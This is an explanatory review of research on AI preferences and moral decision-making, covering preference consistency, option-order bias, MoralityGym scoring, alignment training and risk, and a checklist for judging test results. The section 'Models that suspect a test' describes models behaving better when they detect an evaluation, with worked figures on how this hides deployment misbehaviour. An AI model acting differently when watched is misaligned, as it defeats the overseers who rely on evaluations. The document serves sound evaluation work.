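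Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the chance of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so this is strong evidence that the models' preferences are ordered. But many of the comparisons were easy, and a model that is consistent on those may still be inconsistent about close moral choices.

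In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on harder comparisons, using every pair from four sets of 50 items, including people to sacrifice in the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas. In one cycle of choices, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

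The researchers suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so the combined choices form a cycle. On the driving dilemmas, they estimated that Gemma 4 31B used one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B used almost five. The estimate for DeepSeek is doubtful because the method was reliable only up to four rankings in trials on artificial data. If this explanation is right, an average over many answers can describe a policy that no individual user encounters.

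Their main statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A single utility function can fail this test when some utilities vary more than others. For example, if A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, then under the formula used by Mazeika and colleagues, B beats C almost every time but A beats C only about 75 per cent of the time. Failing the test therefore does not by itself refute their kind of fit. A stable cycle like the one involving the athlete does refute it, at least for those three options, because under the formula the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

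### Wording and option order

A model may also choose an option because of its position. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In either order, it took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging the results from both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, which improved the fit for many models.

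That reading is plausible for GPT-4o, whose answers changed sensibly with the price, but not for every model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. Averaging its answers across orders would make this model look indifferent to everything, when the test has failed to measure its preferences. An assessor should therefore report the results for each order before combining them.

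Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed very little. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, both orders and random labels, and still found significant inconsistency when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately. Wording and order therefore do not explain all of it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that even a perfect fit applies only to the items and prompts tested.

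### Whether fitted preferences guide conduct

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Utilities fitted for seven models predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

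Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told how important it was to perform well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could do better. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other settings. This is a useful warning, but their experiment tests only one way preferences might matter. A care model should work equally well for patients it ranks high and low, so a null result here is partly good news. The same model might still follow its ranking when deciding which patient to visit first, and only a test of that decision would show whether it does.

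### Conduct in sequential tasks

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated dilemmas for reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. An agent moves around a small grid towards a goal while runaway trolleys threaten people, animals or robots. It can pull levers, push someone or carry on. The designer supplies a ranked list of moral norms, and the program scores how well the agent's policy follows them.

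In one dilemma, doing nothing kills five people, pulling a lever kills three and pushing a bystander kills one. One norm is to minimise deaths, with a score of 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. The other is not to harm anyone by pushing them. The higher-ranked norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1, which gives these overall scores:

| Action | Deaths | "Do not push" ranked first | "Minimise deaths" ranked first |
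|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When the ban on pushing is ranked first, letting five people die scores almost the same as saving two of them. An assessor who saw only the total of 0.995 would think the agent had done nearly perfectly, so she also needs the score for each norm.

Rosen and colleagues compared four learning methods with random behaviour. In the standard lever dilemma, with harm to humans as the top concern, an agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.037, compared with 0.297 for random behaviour. An agent whose reward also included a penalty for breaking the norms scored 0.935, and this method ranked first in every scenario they tabulated. An agent trained to keep moral costs below a limit scored 0.890 with one algorithm and 0.024 with another, so including a constraint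 in the design does not guarantee that the trained agent will satisfy it.

The training penalty and the final score were based on the same norms, so the top result shows only that the agent learned what its designers specified. Random behaviour scored 0.955 in one dilemma involving self-sacrifice, so a score of 0.95 there would mean very little. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that the strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal importance.

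### Alignment training and risk

Training a model to behave ethically can change how it treats risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with five tasks from economics, repeating each 100 times. Some models readily took risks and others were very cautious, and their ranking stayed fairly stable when the stakes rose. They then fine-tuned five models on fewer than 200 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10 per cent rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduced its willingness to take risks by 2 to 8 per cent.

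Mistral 7B changed most. In one task it had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67 per cent chance of losing the stake and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet everything. The original model bet $5.65 on average and the fine-tuned one $1.05. With $100 available, the average bet fell from $58.75 to nothing. (If a model took "win two and a half times" to include its own stake, the bet would lose money on average, and refusing it would not show caution.)

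Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as lasting risk aversion because instructions could not reverse it. When told to love risk, the fine-tuned model still bet nothing. But in a more realistic investment task, it put 3.92 out of 10 into the risky asset when told to love risk and 3.61 when told to avoid it. The original model put in 7.23 and 3.56 under the same instructions. The training may therefore have made the model less responsive to instructions as well as more cautious. Fine-tuning another copy on a similar number of morally neutral examples would help separate the effects of the ethical content from those of fine-tuning itself.

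The tasks also concern money, so a designer cannot infer from them how a rescue robot would choose between saving one person for certain and a chance of saving three. She should test that choice directly, and again after any further training.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even a perfectly competent agent with a known objective can be unpredictable in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its present patients. The hospital now wants to use it for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only two-fifths of the original patients had. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far:

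| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. The earlier data cannot show which model the AI has, because they do not show how the other three-fifths of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed.

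Behaviour can still rule out some decisions, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when it does. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in the original data. They also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as harmful or fair. The practical remedy is to include the second drug in the trials before relying on the AI to prescribe alongside it.

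### Models that suspect a test

Many tests use trolley problems and other well-known dilemmas, which a language model can easily recognise. If it detects signs of a test, it may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is hard to interpret.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, it will misbehave in 0.4 per cent of them. In real use, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 10 per cent, which is 25 times as high.

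An assessor can compare runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test with runs in which it did not. But if the model writes this in about 96% of runs, she would need about 2,500 runs to get 100 without it, and a model may suspect a test without writing so. More realistic tests would help, as would checking how the system behaves in actual use.

### Judging a test result

Suppose a supplier reports that its care model phoned for help in all 100 simulated falls. Before relying on this, an assessor can work through these questions:

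1. **What did the model have to do?** Placing the call in a simulation is better evidence than agreeing that someone should call.
2. **How would a trivial program score?** One that phones every night would also pass, so the test needs nights without a fall.
3. **Does the result survive a change in wording, option order or scoring?** If not, the assessor should report the range of results instead of the average.
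4. **Is the tested system the one people will use?** It should have the same version, instructions and number of models working together.
5. **Which real conditions are missing?** If no simulated resident fell behind the sofa, the result says little about falls that the sensor cannot detect.
6. **Did the model suspect a test?** If it often did, the runs without suspicion deserve a separate count.
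7. **How high could the failure rate still be?** A model that misses 3 per cent of falls has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent trials. The result is therefore compatible with missing up to about 30 falls in 1,000, even if real falls are just like the simulated ones.
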